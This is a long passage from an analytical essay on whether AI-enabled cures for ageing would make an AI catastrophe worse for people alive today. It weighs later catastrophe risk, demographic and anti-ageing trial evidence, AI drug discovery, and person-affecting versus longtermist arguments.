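The same reasoning applies to a person who has stopped ageing. The 1,400-year figure is based on a 0.07% yearly chance of death, which excludes events that would kill everyone at once. If such events have a constant yearly chance x, life expectancy without ageing falls to 1/(0.0007 + x) years. The ordinary life expectancy of 40 years also falls, to 1/(0.025 + x), but by much less.

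| Yearly risk of catastrophe (x) | Risk over a century | Life expectancy without ageing | Life expectancy at today's death rates | Value of p at which longer lives supply half the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,400 | 40 | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 590 | 38 | 7% |
| 0.18% | 17%, or one in six | 400 | 37 | 10% |
| 1% | 63% | 93 | 29 | 44% |

A risk of one in six per century removes about 70% of the life that a cure for ageing would give. The rest is still more than ten times an ordinary remaining life, so longer lives still matter a great deal to anyone who puts p well above 10%. If the risk were 1% a year, longer lives would little more than triple the loss from a catastrophe, even if everyone were sure to get them.

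The project from the previous section was worth 14 years per person. If the risk after AI arrives is one in six per century, it is worth 4 years, and if that risk is 1% a year, it is worth less than one. Safety work is therefore worth more when the danger on AI's arrival is larger, because there is more to prevent, but worth less when the danger afterwards is larger, because survivors have fewer years to live.

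If AI posed a new risk every year, Thorstad's result would apply almost exactly. Eliminating one year's risk x would add x/(0.0007 + x) years to the average person's life, which is always less than one year, however long people could live in a safer world. Thorstad's model has a similar limit of one century of human existence.

The same risk reduces the longtermist total far more than it reduces these lifespans. At a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity could expect about five more centuries, or some 50 billion lives, 2,000 times fewer than Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure. That risk divides the 1,400-year life by 3.5 and takes only about 7% off the ordinary 40 years. Thorstad accepts that some safety work may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, and that the argument about perils does little to challenge such work. Counting extra centuries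 of life for those people makes the case for that work more vulnerable to the argument.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that preventing a pandemic leaves humanity exposed to other risks. Allowing for a total risk of 20% per century raises the cost per life-year in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's pandemic study, which Lewis drew on, about 400-fold. In one of the study's models, the range rises from $31–$1,600 to $12,500–$625,000, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health charities. Lewis's own estimate hardly changes, because it counts only the ordinary lifespans of people alive at the time.

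*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds a similar pattern in whole societies, where a higher risk of extinction makes people discount the future more heavily and so weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it. The model treats individual death differently, because parents who care about their descendants can make up for their own mortality by having children. On a person-affecting view, that difference disappears because a birth does not compensate for a death. A victim loses the same number of years whether they die in an accident or an extinction.

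### How soon the danger would have to pass

For someone alive now, the length of the dangerous period matters at least as much as the level of risk. If the one-in-six risk lasted for a single century and then vanished, life expectancy without ageing would be about 1,200 years. A risk of 1% a year would leave about 875 years if it lasted for 50 years, but only 250 if it lasted for 200. The longtermist case can withstand a longer dangerous period. After ten centuries at 20% risk each, humanity would still have an 11% chance of surviving to an enormous future, but most of the extra years a person alive today could expect would be lost. Aschenbrenner's model allows risk to rise for several centuries before it falls. That fall could preserve the longtermist case but come too late for anyone now living.

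Uncertainty about later risk helps the near-term argument. Suppose there is a 50% chance that later risk is zero, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years, and a 50% chance that it is 1% a year, which gives 93 years. The person's life expectancy is the average of the two, about 750 years, whereas a known risk of 0.5% a year would give about 175. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes the corresponding point about humanity, that a constant discount for extinction would be right only if people were sure of a fixed rate.

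Ord's one in six also needs care as an estimate of later risk. It includes the danger from AI, which a calculation about AI has usually already counted as the chance of catastrophe when AI arrives, so applying the whole figure to the years after AI has succeeded would count that danger twice. It also includes catastrophes that people would survive, and it covers only this century. But the 1,400-year figure leaves out later risk altogether, which amounts to assuming that the time of perils ends as soon as AI succeeds.

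In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that shared human aims could help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons, and that without it the risk from other technologies looks set to rise. Thorstad's papers do not test this possibility. He mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage such risks, but sets the idea aside as too hard to settle within a paper. His objections to the claims that wisdom, wealth or space settlement will end the time of perils therefore do not rule out the most relevant possibility, that AI will end it.

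The physicist Michael Nielsen is much less hopeful. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whether or not it escapes control, because it makes dangerous technologies easier to create. A system that understands biology well enough to stop ageing might also help someone design a pathogen. If Nielsen is right, AI could obey its users and cure ageing while the yearly risk stayed high, and people would not get the centuries of life that the cure made possible. Longtermists also need the risk to fall after AI succeeds. This is the assumption on which the two arguments overlap most, and there is little evidence for or against it because nobody has observed a world with superintelligent AI.

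### A common origin in transhumanism

Some critics object to where the two arguments came from. Transhumanism is the programme of using technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls the effective altruism movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and describes how, from about 2000, transhumanists began to present their aims as humanitarian, with some promising to save lives. In 2002 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence suggested to donors that a small donation could hardly do more good anywhere else. In 2006 Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on ageing, argued that over 100,000 people die every day of causes that almost never kill the young. De Grey thought a cure for ageing would add more healthy years than even feeding the starving.

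Other transhumanists, especially Bostrom, emphasised extinction. In a 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", he estimated that delaying settlement of the surrounding galaxies by one second would lose more than 10^29 possible lives, and concluded that reducing existential risk mattered even more than settling them quickly. Gleiberman regards longtermism as this argument under a new name. The two are historically linked, and Gustafsson and Kosonen cite the same paper when they note that their case depends on extreme life extension.

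The origin of a claim does not make it false. Death rates at age 20 are the same whoever quotes them, and an anti-ageing drug would work or fail whatever its sponsors hoped. But if the people who find the near-term case convincing come largely from the circle that already accepted the long-term one, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be. People who hoped to live for centuries before they estimated p may also have estimated it generously, which is a reason to look for figures from biologists and forecasters outside the movement. Gleiberman's stronger suggestion, that the movement's leaders used global poverty as a stepping stone to these aims, is about motives and doesn't affect whether the estimates are right.

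### How much speculation each argument needs

Gleiberman also accuses Bostrom of what the philosopher Alfred Nordmann named "speculative ethics", in which a writer asks what would follow if some technology existed and then starts treating it as imminent. Estimates that use 1,400 years for every survivor are open to this criticism. Multiplying the extra years by p partly addresses it, but p is still a matter of judgement.

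In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object that probabilities of superintelligent AI come from asking experts about something that has never happened, and are quite unlike the frequencies of coin tosses. They add that longtermists then multiply these probabilities by almost limitless future generations, so that extinction outweighs every present concern, including human rights.

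The objection about multiplication applies much less to living people. With p at 10% and L at 1,400 years, longer lives raise the loss from a catastrophe a little over fourfold, which is enough to change some priorities but not to override everything else. The objection about guesswork applies in full, and the long-life figures are especially likely to mislead because a life expectancy of 1,400 years looks like a measured statistic.

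Loi and colleagues add that risk estimates tend to neglect long chains of causes, such as abuses of rights that erode democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate against a shared threat. Such failures could determine x, so a near-termist who hopes for centuries of life has a reason to care about the institutions that AlgorithmWatch wants to protect.

Defenders can reply that near-termists need good conditions to last for centuries and reach billions of people, whereas longtermists need them to last for aeons and reach trillions. Thorstad's work on cumulative risk shows how large the difference is. Bostrom's 2013 estimate of 10^16 future lives is based on a population of a billion people lasting a billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long, the risk per century has to stay below about two in a million. By comparison, someone with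 a 0.07% risk of death each year can expect to live about 1,400 years. If catastrophe adds another 0.07% a year, or about 7% per century, they can still expect half of that. The near-term argument can therefore hold at a risk tens of thousands of times higher.

Someone can therefore consistently find the longtermist's assumption about risk incredible and the near-termist's reasonable. This reply doesn't defend the near-termist's assumptions about medicine, which longtermists don't need. Nor does it answer someone who rejects longtermism because they think nobody can estimate risks more than a few decades ahead. For that person, 7% per century is as much a guess as two in a million, and about 93% of a 1,400-year life would fall after the next hundred years.

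## How strong the evidence for AI-enabled life extension is

The long-life assumption combines two claims with very different support. The first is that medicine could add a few decades to the lives of people who are already adults, and researchers can test parts of this now in mice, dogs and small human trials. The second is that medicine could hold people at a young adult's death rate for centuries, which no treatment has achieved in any mammal. Most of the life-years that make the near-term stakes so large come from the second claim.

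### How much a treatment would have to do

In rich countries, an adult's annual chance of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If that chance is 0.07% at age 30, a 30-year-old can expect to live about 50 more years. The table shows the same calculation for treatments that slow the doubling, stop it, or return the body to the condition of a 30-year-old and keep it there.

| Effect of the treatment | Years left at 30 | Years left at 50 | Years left at 70 |
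|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 31 | 15 |
| Ageing at half speed | 84 | 48 | 21 |
| Ageing at a tenth of the speed | 250 | 110 | 34 |
| Ageing stops | 1,400 | 250 | 45 |
| Ageing reversed to 30, then stopped | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

Slowing ageing tenfold would give a 30-year-old less than a fifth of the 1,400 years. Stopping it would give a 70-year-old only 45 more years, because a person who stays 70 keeps the death rate of a 70-year-old. So giving everyone alive today 1,400 years requires rejuvenation. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes this, since it describes therapies that restore old people to full youthful vigour. But evidence that a drug slows ageing supports only the upper rows of the table.

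### What records of human lifespans show

S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, argued in 1990 that life expectancy would level off at around 85. In 2024, with three decades of new data, he and his colleagues found that life expectancy at birth in the world's longest-lived populations had risen by an average of only six and a half years since 1990, according to the university's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. They concluded that "radical life extension" was implausible this century, by which they meant life expectancy rising by about 0.3 years every year, as it did in the twentieth century. That is far less than a cure for ageing.

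*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born recently in the populations studied can expect to reach 100. Raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would take a 20% cut in death rates from all causes, because someone who escapes one disease of old age soon meets another. A life expectancy of 110 would require the cure or elimination of most major causes of death. By that figure, an AI system that cured nearly every major disease but did not slow ageing would give the average living person roughly 80 years left to live, twice the usual 40.

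Other demographers agree about the slowdown but disagree about whether it marks a limit. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) studied 450 regions of western Europe in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*. Men's life expectancy rose by about 100 days a year in the 1990s and women's by 72, but by 2018–2019 the gains had fallen to 55 and 35 days. Gains barely slowed in the longest-lived regions. Slower gains elsewhere were associated with higher death rates between the ages of 55 and 74, especially in Germany and France. Ordinary medicine and public health might still lower those rates.

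Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied life expectancy by year of birth. For the generations born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. Under six forecasting methods, the gain falls to between 0.22 and 0.29 years for those born between 1939 and 2000, and none of these generations is forecast to reach an average of 100. More than half of the slowdown comes from smaller improvements in survival among children under five. Preventing infant deaths had added decades to average life expectancy, but so few infants now die in rich countries that little further gain is possible.

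The main reply is that these data cannot show what a treatment for ageing would do, since nobody had one. The biologist William Mair makes this point in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024). Asked whether people will one day live to 300, Mair says "I don't know, yet!" De Grey accepts the paper's data but objects that the paper gives no basis for calling breakthroughs implausible. Olshansky largely concedes this, describing the limit as "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", and recommends more research on slowing ageing.

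The demographic evidence is therefore good evidence about R, remaining life expectancy without a treatment for ageing. Given this evidence, the LessWrong estimate of another 15 years from past trends looks high for rich countries, although poorer countries could still catch up. The evidence is relevant to L, life expectancy with life extension, only if AI cures diseases one at a time.

Olshansky also has a bet with the biologist Steven Austad, who wagered in 2000 that the first person to live to 150 was already alive. Both agree that this would take a breakthrough against ageing, probably by the middle of the century. Austad remains optimistic, while Olshansky is more sceptical. Even if Austad wins, one person reaching 150 would show only that such a long life is possible. The near-term argument depends on billions of people living much longer than 150.

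### Treatments that slow ageing in animals

Several treatments lengthen animals' lives. *Rapamycin, Not Metformin, Mirrors Dietary Restriction-Driven Lifespan Extension in Vertebrates* (Ivimey-Cook, Sultanova and Maklakov, 2025) combined 911 results from 167 papers on eight species, most of them on mice. Animals on restricted diets lived about 19% longer on average. Those given rapamycin, a drug used to prevent rejection of transplanted kidneys, lived about 24% longer. The diabetes drug metformin added about 9%, which could be chance. Results varied widely between experiments. When the researchers kept only studies that met a stricter standard for healthy control animals, rapamycin's effect on mean lifespan was no longer statistically clear.

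Combining drugs seems to help. In *The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan*, the cancer drug trametinib, given from six months of age, raised median lifespan by 7% in female mice and 10% in males. Adding rapamycin increased the gains to 35% and 27%, according to the review *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*. Simpler animals respond more strongly, and silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five*.

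If people responded exactly as mice do, a gain of 24% to 35% would add 18 to 26 years to the world's life expectancy of 73. That gives an L of about 60 to 65, close to Bostrom's modest case. Whether people would respond this way is unknown, and trials in longer-lived animals are only beginning to address it. One trial gives pet dogs weekly rapamycin or a placebo for three years. It had enrolled 158 dogs by 2025 but had no results when the review *Bench to bedside* described it in 2026.

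De Grey answers those who expect only modest gains with the idea of "escape velocity", which the ageing-research estimate described earlier also uses. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), he sided with the bioethicist Leon Kass against biologists who thought that medicine could add perhaps 30% to human lifespan. Kass had argued that modest success in science often leads to advances far beyond what anyone expected. On this view, an extra 20 years matters mostly because people would live to receive the next treatment, and then the one after that.

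The logic is sound, but it requires progress far faster than medicine has ever achieved. Life expectancy would have to rise by at least 365 days a year, and in western Europe it was rising by 35 to 55 days a year just before the pandemic. Each new treatment would also have to repair the damage that earlier ones left. None of the mouse experiments described here shows a series of treatments that keeps postponing death.

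### Trials in people

Pinnelli, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Geroscience Into Clinical Practice*, reviewed the human evidence up to August 2026. They found no definitive evidence that any drug, including rapamycin, metformin and senolytics (which kill worn-out cells that have stopped dividing), extends life in healthy people. Small studies show that some of these drugs reach their targets, but there are no results yet from larger trials of senolytics on whether patients function better. Low doses of rapamycin and related drugs have improved older people's responses to vaccines, which is encouraging but far from evidence that they extend life.

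A proper lifespan trial in people could take decades, so researchers rely on substitutes such as "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA or proteins in the blood. Pinnelli and colleagues warn that a lower reading on a clock does not prove rejuvenation or a lower risk of death. They also doubt that any single target could reverse ageing, because the causes of ageing interact. In the near term, they expect more healthy years but not radical life extension.

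The human experiment most relevant to the long-life assumption tests cell reprogramming, which tries to make old cells young again. Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize in 2012 for showing that four genes could return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. Fully reprogramming cells inside the body risks tumours, so the Boston company Life Biosciences uses only three of the genes, leaving out the one most closely linked to cancer, and aims to stop the process partway. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reported that doctors had treated the first participant by June 2026.

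In October the company presented results from three people with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Each patient had an injection into the eye, then took a daily antibiotic for eight weeks to switch the genes on. The treatment appeared safe, and two of the three showed early signs of better vision (Park, 2026, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*). An independent safety committee has allowed the next group to receive three times the dose, according to the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (2026, *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功*).

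This is a first test in people of the kind of treatment needed for the bottom row of the table. Three patients are too few to show that it works, and vision tests in one organ provide no evidence about the death rate. Reprogramming has also lengthened the remaining lives of aged animals, but treating a whole human body is much harder than treating an eye. *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include the cancer biologist A. M. Shorrocks, doubts that any prominent proposal, including reprogramming, will let people live as long as they like, because the body is so interconnected that slowing ageing without serious side effects would be extremely difficult.

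### What AI has added so far

The best example of an AI-designed drug with some connection to ageing is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib. It blocks a protein called TNIK to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that mostly affects older people. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a 12-week trial, mainly to check safety, in which 71 patients in China received one of three doses or a placebo. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air by the end of the trial, while those on placebo lost 20 millilitres. Each group had only about 18 people, so the result needs confirmation in a larger trial.

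Rentosertib may also affect ageing itself. *AI-Driven Robotics Laboratory Identifies Pharmacological TNIK Inhibition as a Potent Senomorphic Agent* reports automated laboratory experiments in which blocking TNIK reduced the harmful substances that worn-out cells release. Six protein-based ageing clocks also gave younger readings in the lung trial. However, Garth (2026) points out in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* that it is hard to tell whether the drug slowed ageing or only treated a disease that makes people look older on such clocks. Testing the drug in healthy older people would help to separate these explanations.

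AI has so far improved the early stages of drug development more than the late ones. ProMarket cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. Between 80% and 90% passed phase 1, which tests safety, compared with about half of drugs historically. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug helps patients, about 40% passed, the same as for other drugs. This suggests that AI has become good at designing molecules the body tolerates, but that choosing the right biological target is as hard as before. Choosing a target is especially hard for ageing, because researchers disagree about which of its many causes matter most.

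Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, mentions one failure, a drug for the nerve disease ALS that did not get beyond an early trial. No AI-discovered drug had full approval in the United States by October 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the closest is zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but its developers also used physics-based simulation, and people dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered.

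This record is limited evidence about the future, because drugs now in late trials came from systems several years old, and AI has improved enormously since. The near-term argument also concerns AI far more capable than any system that has yet designed a drug. Weak results so far could still be followed by very strong ones. But anyone who assigns a high probability to a cure for ageing is relying on a forecast about AI, with little support from medical results.

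### Predictions from people who build or study AI

The most widely discussed forecast comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, summarises its central idea as the claim that advanced AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. Amodei suggested that this might double the human lifespan to about 150, and argued that this would be on trend because life expectancy had nearly doubled during the twentieth century.

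The trend in life expectancy does not support radical life extension well. Much of the twentieth-century gain came from fewer children dying, and Andrade and colleagues show that this source is nearly exhausted. At the pace they forecast for the leading countries, another century of progress would add 22 to 29 years. Compressing that century of progress into a decade would bring the same gain sooner. For people to live to 150, ageing would have to slow to about a third of its present speed, which would require a new kind of medicine.

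Amodei's forecast is also much more modest than Bostrom's. Someone aged 30 who lived to 150 would have 120 years left, three times the ordinary 40. If the chance of getting the longer life were 10%, this would add only 8 years to the expected loss from an AI catastrophe, whereas a remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years would add 136. People who cite Amodei in support of the 1,400-year assumption are therefore citing a forecast less than a tenth as large.

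Even Haggstrom, a strong critic of rushing towards superintelligence, thinks the prospects for radical life extension look excellent if someone builds a superintelligence that shares human aims, so the assumption is not held only by people who want to speed AI up. But Haggstrom, Amodei and Bostrom all reason from what a vastly more capable intelligence ought to be able to do, while biologists such as Mair reason from what has worked in animals and are less willing to give an answer. Neither method has a track record on this question.

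### How long treatments would take to arrive

Even a perfect drug would have to go through trials. Under current US rules, phases 1 to 3 together take roughly two to seven years when everything goes well. Developing a new drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, and ProMarket attributes most of that cost to trials and their failures, where AI has made almost no difference. There is a good case from this evidence that trials and institutions will determine how quickly life extension arrives.

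But delay matters less to the near-term argument than they might expect. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. A seven-year wait would mean about 430 million deaths, which is terrible but only about 5% of people now alive. About 15% would die during a 20-year wait, and probably more than a third during a 40-year wait. If advanced AI arrives within a couple of decades and can cure ageing, most people now alive would live to benefit. Someone who puts p at 1% must therefore mainly doubt that the biology will work or that the treatment will reach everyone.

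Trials might also become faster. Regulators could approve a drug for one disease of old age, and healthy people could then take it while researchers watched for effects on lifespan. *Age-related diseases as a testbed for anti-aging therapeutics* describes this approach, with lung fibrosis as the test disease. However, early users would not know whether the drug was safe over 50 years, let alone 500.

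Delay would do more harm if the first treatments only slowed ageing. Halving its speed would give a 30-year-old 34 more years but a 70-year-old only about six. Older people would then depend on a second treatment that reversed the damage, and many would die before it came.

### Who would get them

The history of HIV treatment gives some idea of how long a life-saving medicine takes to reach the whole world. Combination therapy became standard in rich countries in 1996. Seven years later, only about 400,000 people in poorer countries were taking it, fewer than one in ten of those who needed it. Indian manufacturers were by then selling copies for a few hundred dollars a year, compared with more than $10,000 for the originals, and large donor programmes followed. By 2023, after 27 years and millions of deaths, about three-quarters of people with HIV worldwide were receiving treatment.

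A similar delay for an ageing treatment would cause fewer deaths than these figures suggest, because poorer countries have younger populations. About half the people in Africa are under 20, and most of them could wait 27 years and still be under 50. But many older people would die during such a wait, and Pinnelli and colleagues note that by 2050 more than two-thirds of the world's people over 60 will live in low- and middle-income countries.

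Modest life extension is likely to spread more widely than radical life extension. Rapamycin is an old drug in pill form that factories could produce cheaply for billions of people. A gene therapy that rejuvenates the whole body, the kind of treatment that would give people centuries, would probably be harder to make and deliver. If only people in today's high-income countries, about a sixth of the world's population, received the treatment, the average p worldwide would be a sixth of theirs.

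Wohns and Promislow (2025), in *Lessons for Responsible Geroscience From the History of Longevity*, argue that equitable access to ageing treatments should be a priority. Whether governments make it one may matter more than the price of the treatments. Advanced AI could make the world rich enough to treat everyone, but generic HIV drugs were cheap for years before most patients got them.

### A defensible range for p and L

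The two claims need separate estimates. For a few extra decades, an L of 60 is reasonable. It roughly matches what the best mouse results would mean for people, and it is below the 80 or so that curing nearly all major diseases would bring. A probability of 20% to 60% seems defensible if advanced AI goes well. The drugs may work less well in people than in mice, but AI could find better ones, and pills are easy to distribute.

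For centuries of life, the range has to be much wider. The chance that AI makes reversing ageing possible might be between 10% and 60%. If it does, the chance that a treatment comes in time for an average living person might be between 40% and 75%, and the chance that it then reaches that person between 25% and 70%. Multiplying the low figures gives 1%, and multiplying the high ones gives about 30%. These numbers are judgements, and another writer could choose different ones. L could be from about 250 years, if ageing slows tenfold, to 1,400. A one-in-six risk of later catastrophes per century would reduce the higher figure to about 400, a reasonable middle value.

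| Claim | L | p | Years added to the ordinary 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few extra decades, middle estimate | 60 | 40% | 8 |
| Centuries, low estimate | 250 | 1% | 2 |
| Centuries, middle estimate | 400 | 5% | 18 |
| Centuries, high estimate | 1,400 | 30% | 408 |

The estimate for a few extra decades could be wrong by a factor of two or three without making much difference. The high and low estimates for extra centuries differ by a factor of about 200, and no experiment now under way will narrow that gap quickly. A treatment that repeatedly returned old mice to the death rate of young ones would justify a much higher p, and failure to develop one despite far more capable AI would justify a lower p.

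However, a sceptic who is uncertain about p cannot just use the low figure. Because the years added are proportional to p, someone who thinks 1% and 30% are equally likely has to use the average, 15.5%. With an L of 400, that adds 56 years and more than doubles the ordinary loss. Nearly all of those added years come from the 30% estimate, which has no better evidence behind it than the 1% estimate.

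## Whether counting only living people answers the charge

Even someone who trusts the higher estimates of p has to answer the charge that centuries of extra life are the kind of distant, speculative benefit that near-termists refuse to count. The usual answer is that the long-life argument counts only people already alive, whereas longtermism goes wrong by giving weight to people who may never exist.

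Critics of longtermism have often objected to that step in particular. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, quotes the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who thinks longtermists give extinction so much weight because they believe that an extra person with a good enough life always makes things better, other things equal. Someone who is thirty today is not an extra person, even if they live to the year 2300.

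Thornley's example of a choice between two donations strengthens the answer. People who would rather save a child from malaria than slightly raise humanity's chance of survival count all 70 years the child would gain, even though most of those years are decades away. If better medicine gave the child 100 more years, they would presumably count those too. It is hard to say why they should stop at 100, or at 500, when the same person would live all those years.

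Counting only living people answers one version of the charge, that the long-life argument counts possible people under another name. But some near-termists rely on time preference or doubts about evidence, neither of which depends on who is alive. Counting everything that could happen to living people also means counting possible lifespans much longer than 1,400 years, as Bostrom recognized more than twenty years ago.

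### Bostrom's argument from 2003

Most of *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) concerns total utilitarians, but Bostrom also asked what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. If no living person survives long enough to use the resources of space, extinction would cut about 40 years from the life of each of the six billion people then alive, a loss of 240 billion life-years. Bostrom put this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing the risk would then be very important but would not override everything else, and the best use of a person's effort would depend on where they could contribute most.

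Bostrom then supposed that a technological breakthrough might come in time for some living people to share in the settlement of space. He argued that nobody should put the chance below about 1%, because forecasts of technology have been so unreliable. Although Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means, Bostrom argued that vast resources could do an individual more good in the future, when technology could turn them into greater mental capacities and longer lives, perhaps billions of years as the person experiences them. A 1% chance of a billion years gives an expected 10 million years, 250,000 times the ordinary 40. Bostrom concluded that losing this chance would be an even stronger reason to avoid extinction than losing the ordinary years.

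Nearly all of the expected gain in this argument comes from the possibility of living a billion years. A 1% chance of living 1,400 years adds only 13.6 expected years to the ordinary 40, while a one-in-a-million chance of living a billion years adds 1,000. A poor forecasting record is a good reason not to be certain that something is impossible, but it is no evidence that anyone could live that long. If the possible gain is large enough, its expected value stays enormous at almost any probability above zero, which is one of the main reasons people distrust longtermism.

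*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* avoids this problem by leaving out uploading and other radical possibilities and assuming a life expectancy of 1,400 years. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom says he would not, all things considered, endorse the person-affecting stance behind this argument, and that it might be one caucus in a "moral parliament".

### Prudential Longtermism

Gustafsson and Kosonen made the idea precise for individuals. "Prudential" value is what is good for a person from that person's own point of view. Prudential Longtermism holds for someone if our acts affect that person's expected prudential value mainly through their effects in the far future. If it holds for enough living people, a person-affecting utilitarian has to become a longtermist. So does someone who puts family and friends first, if it holds for enough of them.

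The claim comes in two strengths. On the weak version, far-future effects supply most of the influence, and on the strong version they supply overwhelmingly more than near-future effects do. The 8% threshold given earlier comes from a test of the weak version, which draws a line at 100 years and asks whether more of a person's expected years fall after it than before it. With m as the yearly chance of death and q as the chance that anti-ageing medicine works for the person, the condition is

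(1/m − 93.7)q > 93.7q + 50(1 − q)

The left side counts the years after the line, and the right side counts the years before it. A constant yearly chance of death also means that the share of a 1,400-year life expectancy falling after year 100 is e^(−100/1400), or about 93%.

Whether the condition holds therefore depends on the evidence about medicine. Under the previous section's middle estimate, a 5% chance of living 400 years, a person can expect to live about 42 years in the next century and 16 after it, so most of the value is still in the near future. Under the high estimate, a 30% chance of living 1,400 years, the person can expect to live 57 years in the next century and about 390 after it.

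For the strong version, Gustafsson and Kosonen require 10,000 times as many expected years after the line as before it. Even if anti-ageing medicine were certain to work, the ratio would be only about 7 at a life expectancy of 770 years and 13.5 at 1,400. Reaching 10,000 would require a yearly risk of death of one in a million, 1,300 times lower than a 30-year-old American's risk today. Cryonics, the freezing of a dead person's brain in the hope of reviving it later, has the same limit, since an accident could still destroy the revived brain. But either technology might keep someone alive until a better one arrived.

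The better thing Gustafsson and Kosonen have in mind is uploading, which means scanning a brain and running a simulation of it on a computer. A simulation could last as long as someone kept it running. But it might not be conscious, and it might not count as the survival of the person scanned. Many philosophers think that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, a chain of memories and similar links between earlier and later selves. A faithful simulation could preserve such a chain, but the links might weaken over time. Suppose each year's self keeps 99% of the previous year's psychology, and a person's reason to care about later selves shrinks in proportion. A simulation that ran for ever would then be worth only as much as 99 years of undiminished life. It would pass the strong test only if each year's self kept 99.9999%.

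Copying offers a way around this. Suppose an uploaded person could have either one simulation that enjoys four good years or two that enjoy three good years each. Adding the years across copies favors the two simulations, six to four, while averaging favors the one, four to three. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue for adding. Starting with the four-year simulation, they add a second that lives for one good year, which can hardly make things worse for the original person. They then take one year from the first simulation and give two to the second, which seems to be an improvement and leaves each with three years. If this is right, the value of a person's future grows with the number of copies, and enough copies could outweigh the fading of psychological links.

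The strong version requires that uploading arrives within someone's lifetime, that the simulations are conscious, that mental continuity is what matters, and that value adds up across copies. Gustafsson and Kosonen think a small chance of all this is enough because the possible value is so large. They acknowledge that this looks like fanaticism about tiny probabilities, but reply that people who depart from expected utility theory can be led through a series of trades that is sure to leave them worse off. Their weak version is much easier to accept because it depends on one technology and a probability many people would consider reasonable.

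### Two reasons to doubt the weight of distant years

Fading links to the present self also matter for someone who never uploads. A person who lived for 1,400 years would presumably forget most of the first century. If those links weakened by 1% a year, a 1,400-year life would be worth about 93 years of undiminished life, with only a third of that value after year 100. Gustafsson and Kosonen note that anti-ageing medicine might then fail even the weak test. Someone could hold a person-affecting view, care fully about every living person, and still give little weight to their distant years.

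Gustafsson and Kosonen also describe a puzzle that casts doubt on very long lives themselves. It adapts the Doomsday Argument, which infers from our early place in human history that the human population will probably not become enormous. Someone who was going to live for 1,400 years would spend most of that time much older than people are now. If a person treats the present moment as a random draw from their own life, being young is evidence that the life will be short. Someone who began with a 10% credence in a 1,400-year life, and otherwise expected to live to 80, would cut that credence to about 0.6%. The credence would fall further for a longer life, so the expected gain would stay at about nine years however long the life might be. This reasoning would remove the astronomical stakes. But the Doomsday Argument is notorious, and few people would let their age overrule good evidence that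 a treatment worked. Gustafsson and Kosonen leave the puzzle unresolved, though they find the standard replies less convincing here than against the original argument.

### Copies, distant aliens and the lack of an upper limit

In 2019 Shulman drew a more general conclusion from the same possibilities. He argued, in reply to Michael Plant's case for short-run benefits, that someone with a person-affecting view might have to care mostly about the long term. With life extension, living people could use the resources that longtermists usually expect future generations to use. The Sun gives off about a billion times more energy than reaches the Earth, and a mind running faster on a computer could fit many years of experience into one calendar year.

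Shulman's other possibilities increase the number of people who count. One is fission, in which a person divides into several successors, as when someone makes two simulations of the same brain. If each successor counts as someone who already exists, the population of existing people could grow without limit. Another is distant aliens. Human influence cannot travel faster than light, so nothing we do can affect births on a planet a million light years away for at least a million years. A necessitarian therefore has to count the people born there in the meantime. If they live long enough to meet a civilisation descended from ours, how that civilisation treats them could matter enormously, even though its own members would not count. A presentist could ignore most of these aliens and count only those who exist now. Shulman acknowledged the uncertainties, including whether any aliens exist.

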